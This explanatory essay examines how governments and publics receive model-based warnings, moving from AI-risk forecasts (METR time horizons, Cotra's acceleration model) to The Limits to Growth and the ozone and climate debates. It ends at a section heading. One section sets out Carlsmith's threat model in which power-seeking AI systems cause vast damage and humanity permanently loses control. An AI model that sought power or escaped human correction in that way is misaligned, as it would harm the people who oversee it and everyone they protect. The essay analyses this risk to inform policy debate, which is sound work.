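# How governments, industry and voters receive model-based warnings about AI risk

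## What is a model-based warning?

A model-based warning is a public warning whose main claim comes from a simulation, an extrapolation or a calculated probability. Scientists have issued such warnings about economic growth, the ozone layer, the climate, nuclear war and epidemics, and in recent years a growing number have been about artificial intelligence. Most of these AI warnings are about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The gravest are about superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task) and loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system).

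Warnings can also rest on testimony, incidents or expert authority instead of a model. An employee who resigns and describes what she saw inside a laboratory gives testimony. An incident can alarm people without anyone commenting on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's safety research began growing faster after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Expert authority depends on who endorses the warning. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad mentions two 2023 public statements about existential risk that leading AI researchers signed.

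As a rough test, a warning is model-based if it would have no support without a calculation. A claim that AI will reach some level by 2029 meets this test, but an employee's story or a report of an incident does not. Critics therefore usually challenge the assumptions behind a model-based warning, whereas they would challenge the witness if the warning were testimony.

Most real warnings rest only partly on a model. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that progress ran about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The doubling comes largely from a model, a trend line through test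 scores, but METR also gathered testimony by interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders who accept the conclusion are partly trusting METR's judgement.

### Projection, forecast and scenario

A projection is what follows from a model if stated conditions hold. In March 2025, METR researchers Kwa, West and colleagues published one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, extending a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. They concluded that if "these results generalize to real-world software tasks", AI could within five years automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

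A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date. On January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published forecasts of AI progress for that year. Within weeks she judged her software engineering forecasts much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The forecasts could be publicly checked and found wrong because they made claims about a particular year.

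A scenario is one detailed, possible course of events, which need not be the most likely one. The European think tank behind CFG's *The future of AI* wrote five, each with its own assumptions and two alternative endings, so that policymakers could test their plans against very different futures. In the one with the title "Plateau", good training data runs short and progress flattens during 2026. Progress did no such thing, but CFG had not forecast that it would. (CFG's own text uses the verb "project" for its scenarios, a fair sample of how loosely people use these words.)

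A conditional projection easily becomes an unconditional prediction by the time it reaches the public. A reporter short of space might cut the claim about month-long tasks by dropping the condition about real-world software, then the word "software", then the fact that "can complete" meant succeeding half the time. The public then reads that "AI will do a month's work by 2030". Even close readers made this mistake. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that many people took the original paper to predict month-long automation within five years, which it did not do. If the condition fails, the audience will remember a failed prediction even though the projection was never tested.

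### Four kinds of model behind AI warnings

Extrapolated trends are the simplest kind of model-based warning. The best known concerns the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one-second choices to projects of about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of them and ran 13 AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve of its chance of success against task length, and took the time horizon to be the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

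The extrapolation assumes that the horizon, H₀ today, doubles every d months, so after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/d). Going from 50 minutes to a working month of 167 hours is a 200-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings. At seven months each, that takes about four and a half years, and Kwa and colleagues gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031. The result depends heavily on d. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that rate, a horizon of 27 hours would reach 167 hours in under ten months.

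Such a trend line seems more reliable for how fast horizons are growing than for how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Readers also tend to read too much into the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work, because the test tasks are tidy, self-contained and need little background knowledge. METR (2026) adds, in a note on the measure's limitations, that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Even at 80%, Kwa and colleagues found horizons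 roughly five times shorter than at 50%.

Internal company data partly tests the condition about real-world tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. That growth is fast, but it started from a much lower level than a 27-hour horizon would suggest. The comparison is inexact because the tasks and scoring differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the gap between extrapolated and real performance is widening.

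Simulations of AI speeding up AI research differ from trend lines because they contain a feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, also simulated feedback loops, between population, industry and resources. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a small model of the time until AI research is almost fully automated. It is a simplified version of a larger model from the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027.

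Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through a version simple enough to follow by hand. She starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled. An AI model's capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If computing power grows no faster than before, then the methods must be improving at more than twice their old pace, and she takes two to three times as her range. Finding better methods requires researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

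pace of discovery = √(labour × experimental computing power).

With experiments held fixed, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so she raises the figure for today to about ten. Anthropic staff said about twelve when asked informally.

The agreement is encouraging, but the model is sensitive to the weight it gives labour. If that weight is one third instead of one half, the same calculation requires 8 to 27 times the labour. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and she concludes only that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

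Surveys that pool expert probabilities need no theory of how AI works. Researchers ask many experts for the chance of some outcome and report a summary figure, which can depend heavily on whether they use the median or the average. If five experts answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%, for example, the median would be 5% and the average almost 14%, and a headline could report either as what experts think. A survey is also close to a warning from authority, since the number is supported only by the judgement of the people who gave it.

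The last kind is an argument that multiplies conditional probabilities. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), broke one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
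- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40%).
- Some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%.

Products of conditional probabilities are sensitive to small changes in their factors. In an example with invented numbers, a disaster requires five steps, each with the same conditional probability.

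| Probability of each step | Probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Hardly anyone can say whether a step about the 2040s deserves a probability of 70% or 80%, yet multiplying five steps at 80% gives 33%, about twice the 17% that five steps at 70% give. Raising only one of the five from 70% to 80% lifts the total from 17% to 19%. Adding a sixth step at 70% lowers it from 17% to 12%, so the result also depends on how many steps the author divides the scenario into.

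Carlsmith knew all this, and when he put low and high estimates into his own argument, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He warned that people may rate the later steps too low because they fail to imagine properly that the earlier ones have come true. He also noted that catastrophe could happen in ways his six steps do not cover, which makes his 5% estimate a lower bound even on his own premises. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative and did not think his premises were precise enough for a strict forecast. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Thorstad objects to a premise rather than the arithmetic. The argument needs a strong version of the claim that AI agents with many different goals would all find power useful, and he finds that the leading defences of the claim do not establish that version.

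### Attention, belief, support and enacted policy

Reception is how an audience responds to a warning. It has four separable steps: people notice the warning (attention), they come to think it is true or likely enough to worry about (belief), they want a particular action taken (support for a policy), and a government adopts a binding measure (enacted policy).

METR's chart of time horizons has spread widely. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting it repeatedly, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who says it introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter. Witkin thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten lives, because the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased. He and Naam have studied the chart far more closely than most people who share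 it, and they reject the conclusions others draw from it.

Two people can both accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about what to do. One may call for a ban while the other wants her own country to build the technology first. Choosing a policy also requires a view about its downsides and about whom to trust, which a trend line or a product of probabilities can't supply. Much depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or rank problems, as distinct from what they think about it. A voter may agree with a warning and still choose a candidate based on food prices. Many people also take their position from an elite cue, a signal from a trusted politician or public figure, which can turn them for or against a policy even when the evidence hasn't changed.

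Even when the public supports a measure, legislators, courts and well-funded political groups can block it. In the United States, a super PAC, a political fund that may raise and spend without limit but may not give money to candidates, can make it politically risky to vote for a popular bill. After a state law has passed, a national law or order on the same matter can override it, which is called preemption. Officials also sometimes adopt a rule before many voters have heard of it, for reasons that have little to do with any model, so the existence of a law is weak evidence that a warning persuaded anyone.

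### Self-defeating forecasts

When a warning does reach the last step, it is hard to judge later, because it may be a self-defeating forecast, one that turns out false because people acted on it. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse within the year, the city repairs it, and it stands. Her forecast was false as worded, but it was useful. It may also have been right about what would have happened without the repair, which nobody can observe.

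Acting on a warning makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the warning was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers think it equally likely that the danger is real, with a 40% chance of disaster if nobody acts, or that there is no danger. If nobody acts and no disaster comes, their confidence in the warning should fall from 50% to about 38%. If people do act, and acting would cut the chance of disaster from a real danger to 10%, then the absence of a disaster should lower their confidence only to about 47%. Successful prevention looks nearly the same as a false alarm, so critics and defenders can each keep their earlier view.

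Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can say that the warning prevented the harm, so the claim needs separate evidence that people changed their behaviour and that the change was large enough to matter. A forecaster can also include the expected response in the estimate. Carlsmith doubted that AI systems would do a trillion dollars of damage partly because he expected smaller failures first, and some response to them. His 5% estimate therefore already accounts for some defences, and no longer applies if people use it as a reason to skip them.

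Claims are easier to score when they can be checked before any policy could have changed the outcome. Cotra's predictions for 2026 were of this sort, and so are claims about a doubling time. To score a conditional projection fairly, one must first check whether the condition held. The claims that matter most to governments are about catastrophe decades away, and they can't be checked in either way for a long time.

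## Why was The Limits to Growth welcomed and then rejected?

In March 1972, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, one of the first warnings from a computer simulation to reach a mass audience. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy scientists, industrialists and officials. Senior politicians in several countries praised it, and it sold millions of copies. By the early 1990s it had a reputation as a failed prophecy, although its main simulation showed no collapse until the twenty-first century.

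Economists pointed out real weaknesses in the model within weeks of publication, so those weaknesses can't explain why support held up until the mid-1970s and then fell away. The oil crisis and the slump that followed, which the model didn't simulate, fit the timing much better.

### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) modelled five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, capital (such as factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It treated the world as a single unit, with one average population, one generalised resource and one class of long-lived pollutants. The computer starts with the values for 1900, calculates how each quantity affects the others over a short period, updates them all and repeats. The economist Nordhaus counted about 150 variables in a later version of the program (*Lethal Model 2*, 1992).

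Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which go into building more factories. Other loops limit growth. A larger population has less food per person, which raises the death rate. Industry uses up the best ores, so extracting each further tonne takes more capital, which leaves less to invest. Pollution lowers harvests and life expectancy.

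The feedback loops that limit growth work slowly. A newborn takes about fifteen years to reach the age of having children, and some carcinogens take up to twenty years to cause illness. In a separate simulation of the pesticide DDT, the team assumed that the world began cutting its use in 1970 and stopped in 2000. The amount of DDT in fish still rose for more than ten years and only returned to its 1970 level in 1995. Delays like these do the most damage when growth is fast. If emissions grow by 5% a year and the harm takes 14 years to appear, emissions have doubled by the time anyone notices.

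The "standard run" assumes no major change in how people behave or how the economy works. Population and industry grow exponentially until resources become so expensive to extract that investment can't replace machines as fast as they wear out. Industrial capital then collapses, along with the farms and hospitals that depend on it, and population falls later.

The Limits to Growth then adds technology to its model runs, mostly from 1975 onwards. Recycling cuts the new resources needed per unit of output to a quarter, and pollution control does the same for pollution.

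| Changes to the standard run | What stops growth |
|---|---|
| None | Scarce resources |
| Double resources | Pollution |
| Double resources, recycling | Pollution |
| Double resources, recycling, pollution control | Food shortage |
| Double resources, recycling, pollution control, double crop yields | Pollution |
| Double resources, recycling, pollution control, perfect birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
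| All of the above | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution together |

Growth ends before 2100 in every row. The runs that avoid collapse all limit growth itself. In one, births equal deaths from 1975, investment only replaces worn-out capital from 1990, and these limits are combined with recycling, pollution control, soil conservation and longer-lasting machinery. Average income settles at about $1,800 a year, half the US average at the time. The Limits to Growth also tests a looser version, with two-child families and steady industrial output, starting in either 1975 or 2000. The 25 years of delay use up about as many resources as the version starting in 1975 uses in 125 years.

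*The Limits to Growth* presents projections, in the terms of the previous section, and says repeatedly that none of its graphs is a prediction. It considers each run valid only until growth ends. But it also says that without major change growth would "certainly stop within the next century". *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (Seefried 2011), a history of the book's reception in Britain and West Germany, notes that the book combined such disclaimers with a claim that a computer could trace the consequences of its assumptions "without error". Readers could therefore find support in the book for treating its graphs as either projections or predictions.

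### The chromium example

The authors explained exponential growth with chromium. The world had known reserves of 775 million tonnes and mined 1.85 million tonnes a year, so the reserves would last about 420 years at a constant rate. But use was growing by 2.6% a year. If use starts at c tonnes a year and grows at a rate r, total use after t years is c(eʳᵗ − 1)/r. Setting this equal to the reserves, and writing s for the 420 years that they would last without growth, gives

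t = ln(1 + rs)/r.

Here rs is 0.026 × 420, or about 10.9. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 2.48, and dividing that by 0.026 gives 95 years. Five times as much chromium would last only 154 years.

This formula leaves out prices, but The Limits to Growth also includes a more detailed model of a resource like chromium. In that model, the price rises as the good ore runs out, users economise and switch to other metals, and mining fades out after about 125 years. Doubling the reserves adds only 20 years. Critics later often attacked the simple formula as if the book contained nothing else.

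### The welcome, 1971 to 1973

Criticism of growth was already fashionable when *The Limits to Growth* came out. Seefried traces it to 1960s writers such as the economists John Kenneth Galbraith, who objected to private wealth amid public poverty, and Edward Mishan, who thought growth was destroying social ties. The book's computer model gave such views added authority. It also appealed to people who believed in planning, because a simulation of the whole world seemed to offer a way to steer it.

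The Club of Rome wanted a strong reaction. According to Piccioni, a historian of the book's reception in Italy, the Club's founder, Aurelio Peccei, thought the message had to be a "shock treatment", and the launch came just before two large United Nations conferences. Gordon (1976), in *Limits to the Growth Debate*, put the number of copies in print after four years at over 2.4 million. The Club's second report, in 1974, used a more sophisticated model that divided the world into regions, but Gordon, himself a critic, observed that it drew nothing like the same response. Technical quality evidently had little effect on how much attention a model received.

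In the United States, Elliot Richardson, President Nixon's secretary of health, education and welfare, called the study too thorough, and its implications too disastrous, to dismiss. The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023) recounts that he compared it with the provisions countries already make against much less likely disasters. This argument for insurance requires only that the warning might be true. Richardson commissioned his own inquiry, but by the time it was finished, the book's reputation had suffered and he had resigned during the Watergate scandal.

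British officials took an interest in world models before *The Limits to Growth* was published. In July 1971 Alan Cottrell, the government's chief scientific adviser, read about an earlier model by Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer whose method *The Limits to Growth* used. Cottrell called the approach the most important development of its kind since Keynes's *General Theory*. Edward Heath's government set up an interministerial Committee on World Future Trends in response to Forrester's book and to *Blueprint for Survival*, a manifesto in the magazine *The Ecologist*. The committee looked for risks that mattered to a trading nation, and worried about population growth in developing countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials. Seefried found that criticism of economic growth played no part in its work.

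West German politicians took up more of the message. Erhard Eppler, the Social Democratic minister for development aid, accepted it enthusiastically and argued that rich countries' preoccupation with growth would be devastating for poor ones. Willy Brandt, the chancellor, was more guarded. He thought the slogan of zero growth was a mockery of people in poverty, though he agreed that growth measured only in quantities did damage. The Social Democrats put "quality of life" in the title of their 1972 election manifesto. On the right, Richard von Weizsäcker of the Christian Democrats said that growth was not an absolute value.

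Seefried attributes the difference between the two countries partly to British politics, where strikes and fear of unemployment dominated the left. British scientists were also quicker to criticise the method. They remembered Thomas Malthus, whose forecast that population would outrun food had failed.

The most radical response came from Sicco Mansholt, the European commissioner for agriculture. In February 1972, having seen the MIT findings before publication, he wrote to the Commission's president proposing that Europe plan for lower material consumption. He became president himself in March, but his fellow commissioner Raymond Barre opposed the idea, and the French Communists denounced the letter as a programme of austerity. Mansholt left office in January 1973 without getting such a policy adopted. Praise from ministers had led to inquiries, speeches and a manifesto, but hardly any binding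 measures to limit growth.

### Prices, assumptions and poor countries

The economist Wilfred Beckerman called The Limits to Growth "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense". Economists objected mainly that the model had no working price system. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and people then use less of it, look for more of it and invent substitutes.

Nordhaus (1973) set out the theory of how such a price moves. The owner of a deposit can sell a tonne now and earn interest on the money, or leave it in the ground. She will wait only if she expects the price to rise as fast as her money would grow. If extraction costs nothing and the future is certain, the price y therefore rises each year by

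Δy = i × y,

where i is the interest rate. At 5% it doubles about every 14 years, so users have decades of warning before the last tonne is gone. Both sides could point to actual prices. Meadows and colleagues cited a 500% rise for mercury in twenty years, whereas Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, a *New York Times* review with the same title as the book, said that resource prices in general had stayed low.

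The reviewers' stronger objection was that the model let demand grow exponentially but allowed only one-off improvements in technology. For chromium, a single cut of three quarters in use per unit of output would extend the 95 years to about 146. If efficiency instead improved by 2.6% every year, it would cancel the growth in demand and the reserves would last the full 420 years. At 3% a year, total use would shrink and the reserves would never run out. In *Is the end of the world at hand?*, Solow (1973) concluded that the model's result was "more nearly an assumption than a conclusion".

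Meadows and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They argued that technology only moves growth on to the next limit, and that each further improvement costs more than the last. In one US city, removing 42% of sulphur dioxide and 66% of soot and dust from the air was projected to cost $7.5 million, while removing 48% and 69% was projected to cost $26 million. Rising costs are a fair reason to doubt that pollution control can improve forever, but they don't show where improvement must stop, and the caps Meadows and colleagues chose were guesses.

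I think the economists had the stronger argument on minerals. Their argument is weaker on pollution, because nobody owns the atmosphere and no price rises as it fills up. Nordhaus, whose 1992 article is otherwise harshly critical, conceded that economists could not promise that markets would solve environmental problems. He thought any real limits were more likely to come from waste or a lack of political will than from a shortage of resources.

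Researchers at the University of Sussex attacked the assumptions more generally. Christopher Freeman described the book as "Malthus with a computer", and his group complained of a "computer fetishism" that gave the output more authority than the guesses behind it justified. For example, *The Limits to Growth* had very little data on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so it used a guessed curve in which a tenfold increase in pollution does almost nothing and a hundredfold increase does great harm.

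The Limits to Growth openly defended its choice of curves. It reported that trying several curves hardly changed the general pattern of growth and collapse, because the pattern came from the model's feedback loops and delays much more than from exact numbers. It also argued that politicians would use some model in any case, usually an unwritten one that nobody could inspect. The second argument is good, but the first answers only critics who disputed the numbers. A missing loop, such as one in which scarcity speeds up invention, would be a fault in the model's structure.

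The left had a different complaint, about inequality. The West German writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger and others pointed out that a club of entrepreneurs could afford to question growth. The Sussex group argued that wealth would never be fairly redistributed without growth. In Argentina, the scientists of the Bariloche Group said that zero growth would secure Western domination and deny developing countries the chance to grow, and they built their own world model.

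Meadows and colleagues wanted a stable world in which everyone's basic needs were met, and one of their runs diverts capital to food so that nobody goes hungry. But World3 has no countries or classes, so they could not say who would give up what. Gordon reports that at the Club of Rome's 1976 meeting in Philadelphia, the members appeared to reject the idea of insurmountable physical limits and turned towards relations between rich and poor countries.

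### Publishing the popular book first

The MIT team had been preparing a detailed paper for scientific review. According to the Club of Rome, a meeting planned for a few dozen scientists grew into a launch for hundreds of dignitaries and the world's press, and a non-technical summary by Donella Meadows became the bestseller. Purvis, in a later essay also titled *The Limits to Growth*, cites Walter Hecox's 1976 argument that publishing the popular book two years before the full technical report weakened its scientific impact.

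The book came out before its technical report, so critics could complain that they could not check the equations, and others could dismiss the book without trying to. Purvis thinks that the first reactions came mostly from prejudice. That seems too generous to the book's authors, because Forrester's similar model had been in print since 1971. *Cassandra's curse* (Bardi, 2011), which strongly sympathises with the book, also counts Nordhaus and the Sussex group among the few early critics who went into depth. A technical report in 1972 would not have answered the objection about prices, but it might have directed the argument towards particular equations and away from whether MIT had staged a publicity stunt.

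A later launch would have missed the conferences that Peccei was aiming for. Gordon complained in 1976 that none of the scholarly rebuttals had anything like the book's resonance. The early launch damaged the authors' reputation among specialists long before it did so with the public.

### The oil crisis and the slump

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their exports, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Many people thought this was the limit the book had described. German and British members of the Club of Rome believed it vindicated the book.

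The 1973 oil shortage came from a political decision, and the standard run in *The Limits to Growth* has no crisis in the 1970s, so the shortage did not confirm the book's warning. *The Limits to Growth* had said, in a passage few people seem to have remembered, that pressure from producing countries might cause trouble long before physical scarcity did.

The oil crisis had at first helped *The Limits to Growth*, but it began to hurt the book during the slump of 1974–75. As factories closed, zero growth sounded like a policy of unemployment, and some West Germans came to think that environmental policy was holding back the economy. Nordhaus recalls that concerns about oil prices, debt and falling wage growth pushed aside vaguer worries about the distant future. When oil became cheap again in the 1980s, Bardi argues, people who had taken the oil crisis for the predicted catastrophe saw its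 end as a refutation of the book.

Parts of the message survived because politicians could separate them from zero growth. They could add clean air and public services to their aims under the name "quality of life" without asking anyone to become poorer. In economic policy, "qualitative growth" served the same purpose until "sustainability" replaced it. In 1987 a United Nations commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The debate also helped bring about the West German Green party, whose founders included Herbert Gruhl, a former Christian Democrat. But Brandt's government had set up its environment department in 1969–70, before the book appeared, so not all of West Germany's environmental policy resulted from the warning.

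### The Global 2000 report

In 1977 US President Jimmy Carter revived the idea of a world projection. He asked the State Department and the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, to project population, resources and the environment to the end of the century. *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, published in July 1980, concluded that if present trends continued, the world of 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less ecologically stable. The report relied mainly on models that government agencies already used, which made it harder to dismiss as the work of outsiders.

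Carter lost the election four months later. His officials published proposals for acting on the report in January 1981, just before they left office. Ronald Reagan's administration did not adopt them, and it cut the council's budget and dismissed most of its staff. In 1984 the economist Julian Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn answered with *The Resourceful Earth*, which rewrote the report's main conclusion to predict a less crowded and less polluted world. It was still too early for the projections to have failed, but the government had changed, and the new one believed that markets and technology would solve such problems.

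### How a table became a list of failed predictions

Bardi dates the final loss of the book's reputation to 1989, when Ronald Bailey attacked it and Forrester in *Forbes*. According to Bailey, *The Limits to Growth* had predicted that gold would run out by 1981, petroleum by 1992, and mercury, tin and zinc in between. In 1992 the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, commenting on Nordhaus's article, gave a similar list of metals that should already have run out.

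The dates come from the table that contains the chromium figure. For petroleum, The Limits to Growth gave 31 years if use stayed constant, 20 years if use kept growing, and 50 years if use kept growing but reserves were five times as large. Adding 20 years to 1972 gives Bailey's date of 1992. He left out the conditions, which turned a calculation about known reserves into a forecast.

Bardi calls the accusation plain wrong, but *The Limits to Growth* made the mistake easy to make. It describes the middle column as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth in use continued, and states that copper "would actually last only 21 years" on that assumption. Even the column that assumes reserves five times as large has gold running out by 2001. In *50 years of limits to growth*, Holme, a modeller who admires the project, objects to defenders who reinterpret the book to excuse its failures,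 and points out that the public takes scientists' words at face value.

### Comparing World3 with what happened

Since 2000 several researchers have compared the model with data. Graham Turner, an Australian scientist, published the best-known early comparison in 2008. He checked figures for 1970 to 2000 against three of the original runs, and the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2022) describes a comparison she began in 2020 with a later version of the model. The closest matches were a run with twice the resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. The run in which society deliberately stabilises itself fitted worst. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data. They still got overshoot and collapse, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later.

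These results refute the claim that the standard run had failed by 1990, but they are much weaker evidence that a collapse is coming. Up to 2000 the standard run mostly shows growth, so any model that extended existing trends would have fitted fairly well. The refitted model keeps the loops and delays that produce overshoot, so it was likely to overshoot again. Neither exercise tests the assumptions that critics disputed, about how people respond once resources become scarce or pollution becomes dangerous.

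One version of the model, from the 1992 update *Beyond the Limits*, has already been put to a harder test. Nordhaus reported that in its baseline, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades, while industrial output per person peaks around 2010. In fact, world production per person of both food and industrial goods was higher in the early 2020s than in those years. The baseline assumed no major change of policy, but it is hard to name a policy since 1992 that would explain so large a gap in food. Later versions of the model have later peaks, and most of the runs that Herrington compared differ clearly only after about 2020.

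## Why did the ozone warning lead to a treaty and the climate warning to a party divide?

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the century. Nine months later, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. The ozone and climate warnings both relied on models of the atmosphere, and both met resistance from companies that sold the products at fault. Both also had early support from Republicans and Democrats.

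Ozone predictions were much less stable than climate predictions. Official estimates of the eventual ozone loss more than doubled, then fell by at least three quarters, and no model predicted the ozone hole. Climate projections from the same period turned out fairly accurate, so model quality can't explain why ozone got the treaty. A better explanation is that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, realised it could make money from a ban, whereas no large oil company ever saw a way to profit from a ban on oil. This doesn't explain why, about a decade later, American voters split by party over whether the planet was warming.

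### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained how CFCs could deplete it. The CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators hardly react with anything near the ground, and rain doesn't wash them out. They drift upwards until, at 20 to 40 km, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

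Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from ozone. A second reaction frees the chlorine to start again, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The cycle stops temporarily when chlorine takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, but a further reaction can release the chlorine.

Molina and Rowland modeled the atmosphere as a single vertical column. They calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years and that, if emissions stayed constant, their concentration would reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time. Because the gases take years to rise, the damage would keep growing for a while after emissions stopped. The calculation covered only reactions between gases. It left out reactions on solid particles, which Molina and Rowland acknowledged they knew essentially nothing about, and this omission later proved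 important.

### Hansen's three scenarios

Hansen testified on June 23, 1988, during a severe drought. According to Discover's *Endless Summer*, he had "99 percent confidence" that a lasting rise in temperature was under way. He also presented projections for three possible emissions paths. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page kept by climate scientists, compares those projections with temperatures up to 2025.

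| Scenario | Assumption | Warming per decade from 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Emissions keep growing exponentially | 0.35°C |
| B | Emissions grow more slowly | 0.29°C |
| C | Drastic cuts, so that the heating effect levels off after 2000 | 0.15°C |
| Observed | | 0.23°C |

Hansen had called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three", and it was about a quarter too high. Such a projection can fail because the modeller guessed emissions wrongly or because the model responds wrongly to them. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated the two by calculating

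implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF.

Here ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in forcing, the extra heat that the gases trap, in watts per square metre. The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scenario B overestimated warming up to 2017 by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Its warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations. Of the 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked, 10 matched observed temperatures and 14 matched observed warming per unit of forcing.

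Most of scenario B's excess forcing came from CFCs. RealClimate (2018) notes that Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, before the Montreal Protocol, and assumed that CFCs would keep growing. The ozone treaty therefore made the climate projection look exaggerated. The model was probably a little too sensitive as well. It warmed by 4.2°C for doubled carbon dioxide, and RealClimate infers that about 3.6°C would have fit better.

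In 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels told Congress that Hansen had been wrong by 300%. RealClimate reports that Michaels showed a graph from which he had erased Hansen's scenarios B and C. Omitting them made a conditional projection look like a failed forecast. Critics of *The Limits to Growth* had the same effect when they cited its list of metals without the conditions attached to it.

### Early support for both warnings

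American companies and consumers gave up CFC sprays before the federal government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Other large companies followed, and Oregon banned CFC sprays. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences endorsed the theory but advised the government to wait. A month later two federal agencies proposed a phase-out anyway (New Jersey Institute of Technology, *Additional Dates of Interest*). The ban on CFC aerosols followed in October 1978. Most of Europe and Japan were more cautious (Resources, *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*).

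Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Papers from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report three analyses of the years 1970 to 1979, including one by DuPont, and all three found slight increases that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Americans had accepted a model-based warning without visible damage, though giving up one kind of spray can was a small sacrifice. The ban on CFC sprays then reduced the demand for further action, and public interest faded even though refrigerators, foams and solvents still used CFCs.

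The climate warning also had a promising start. Senators from both parties sponsored climate bills in 1988, and that August George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In office he was more hesitant, and his chief of staff, John Sununu, an engineer who distrusted the climate models, resisted binding targets. Bush signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it that October with support from both parties, but the convention contained no binding cuts. The ozone negotiators had begun the same way, with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which provided for research and the exchange of information but did not control CFCs.

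### Industry resistance

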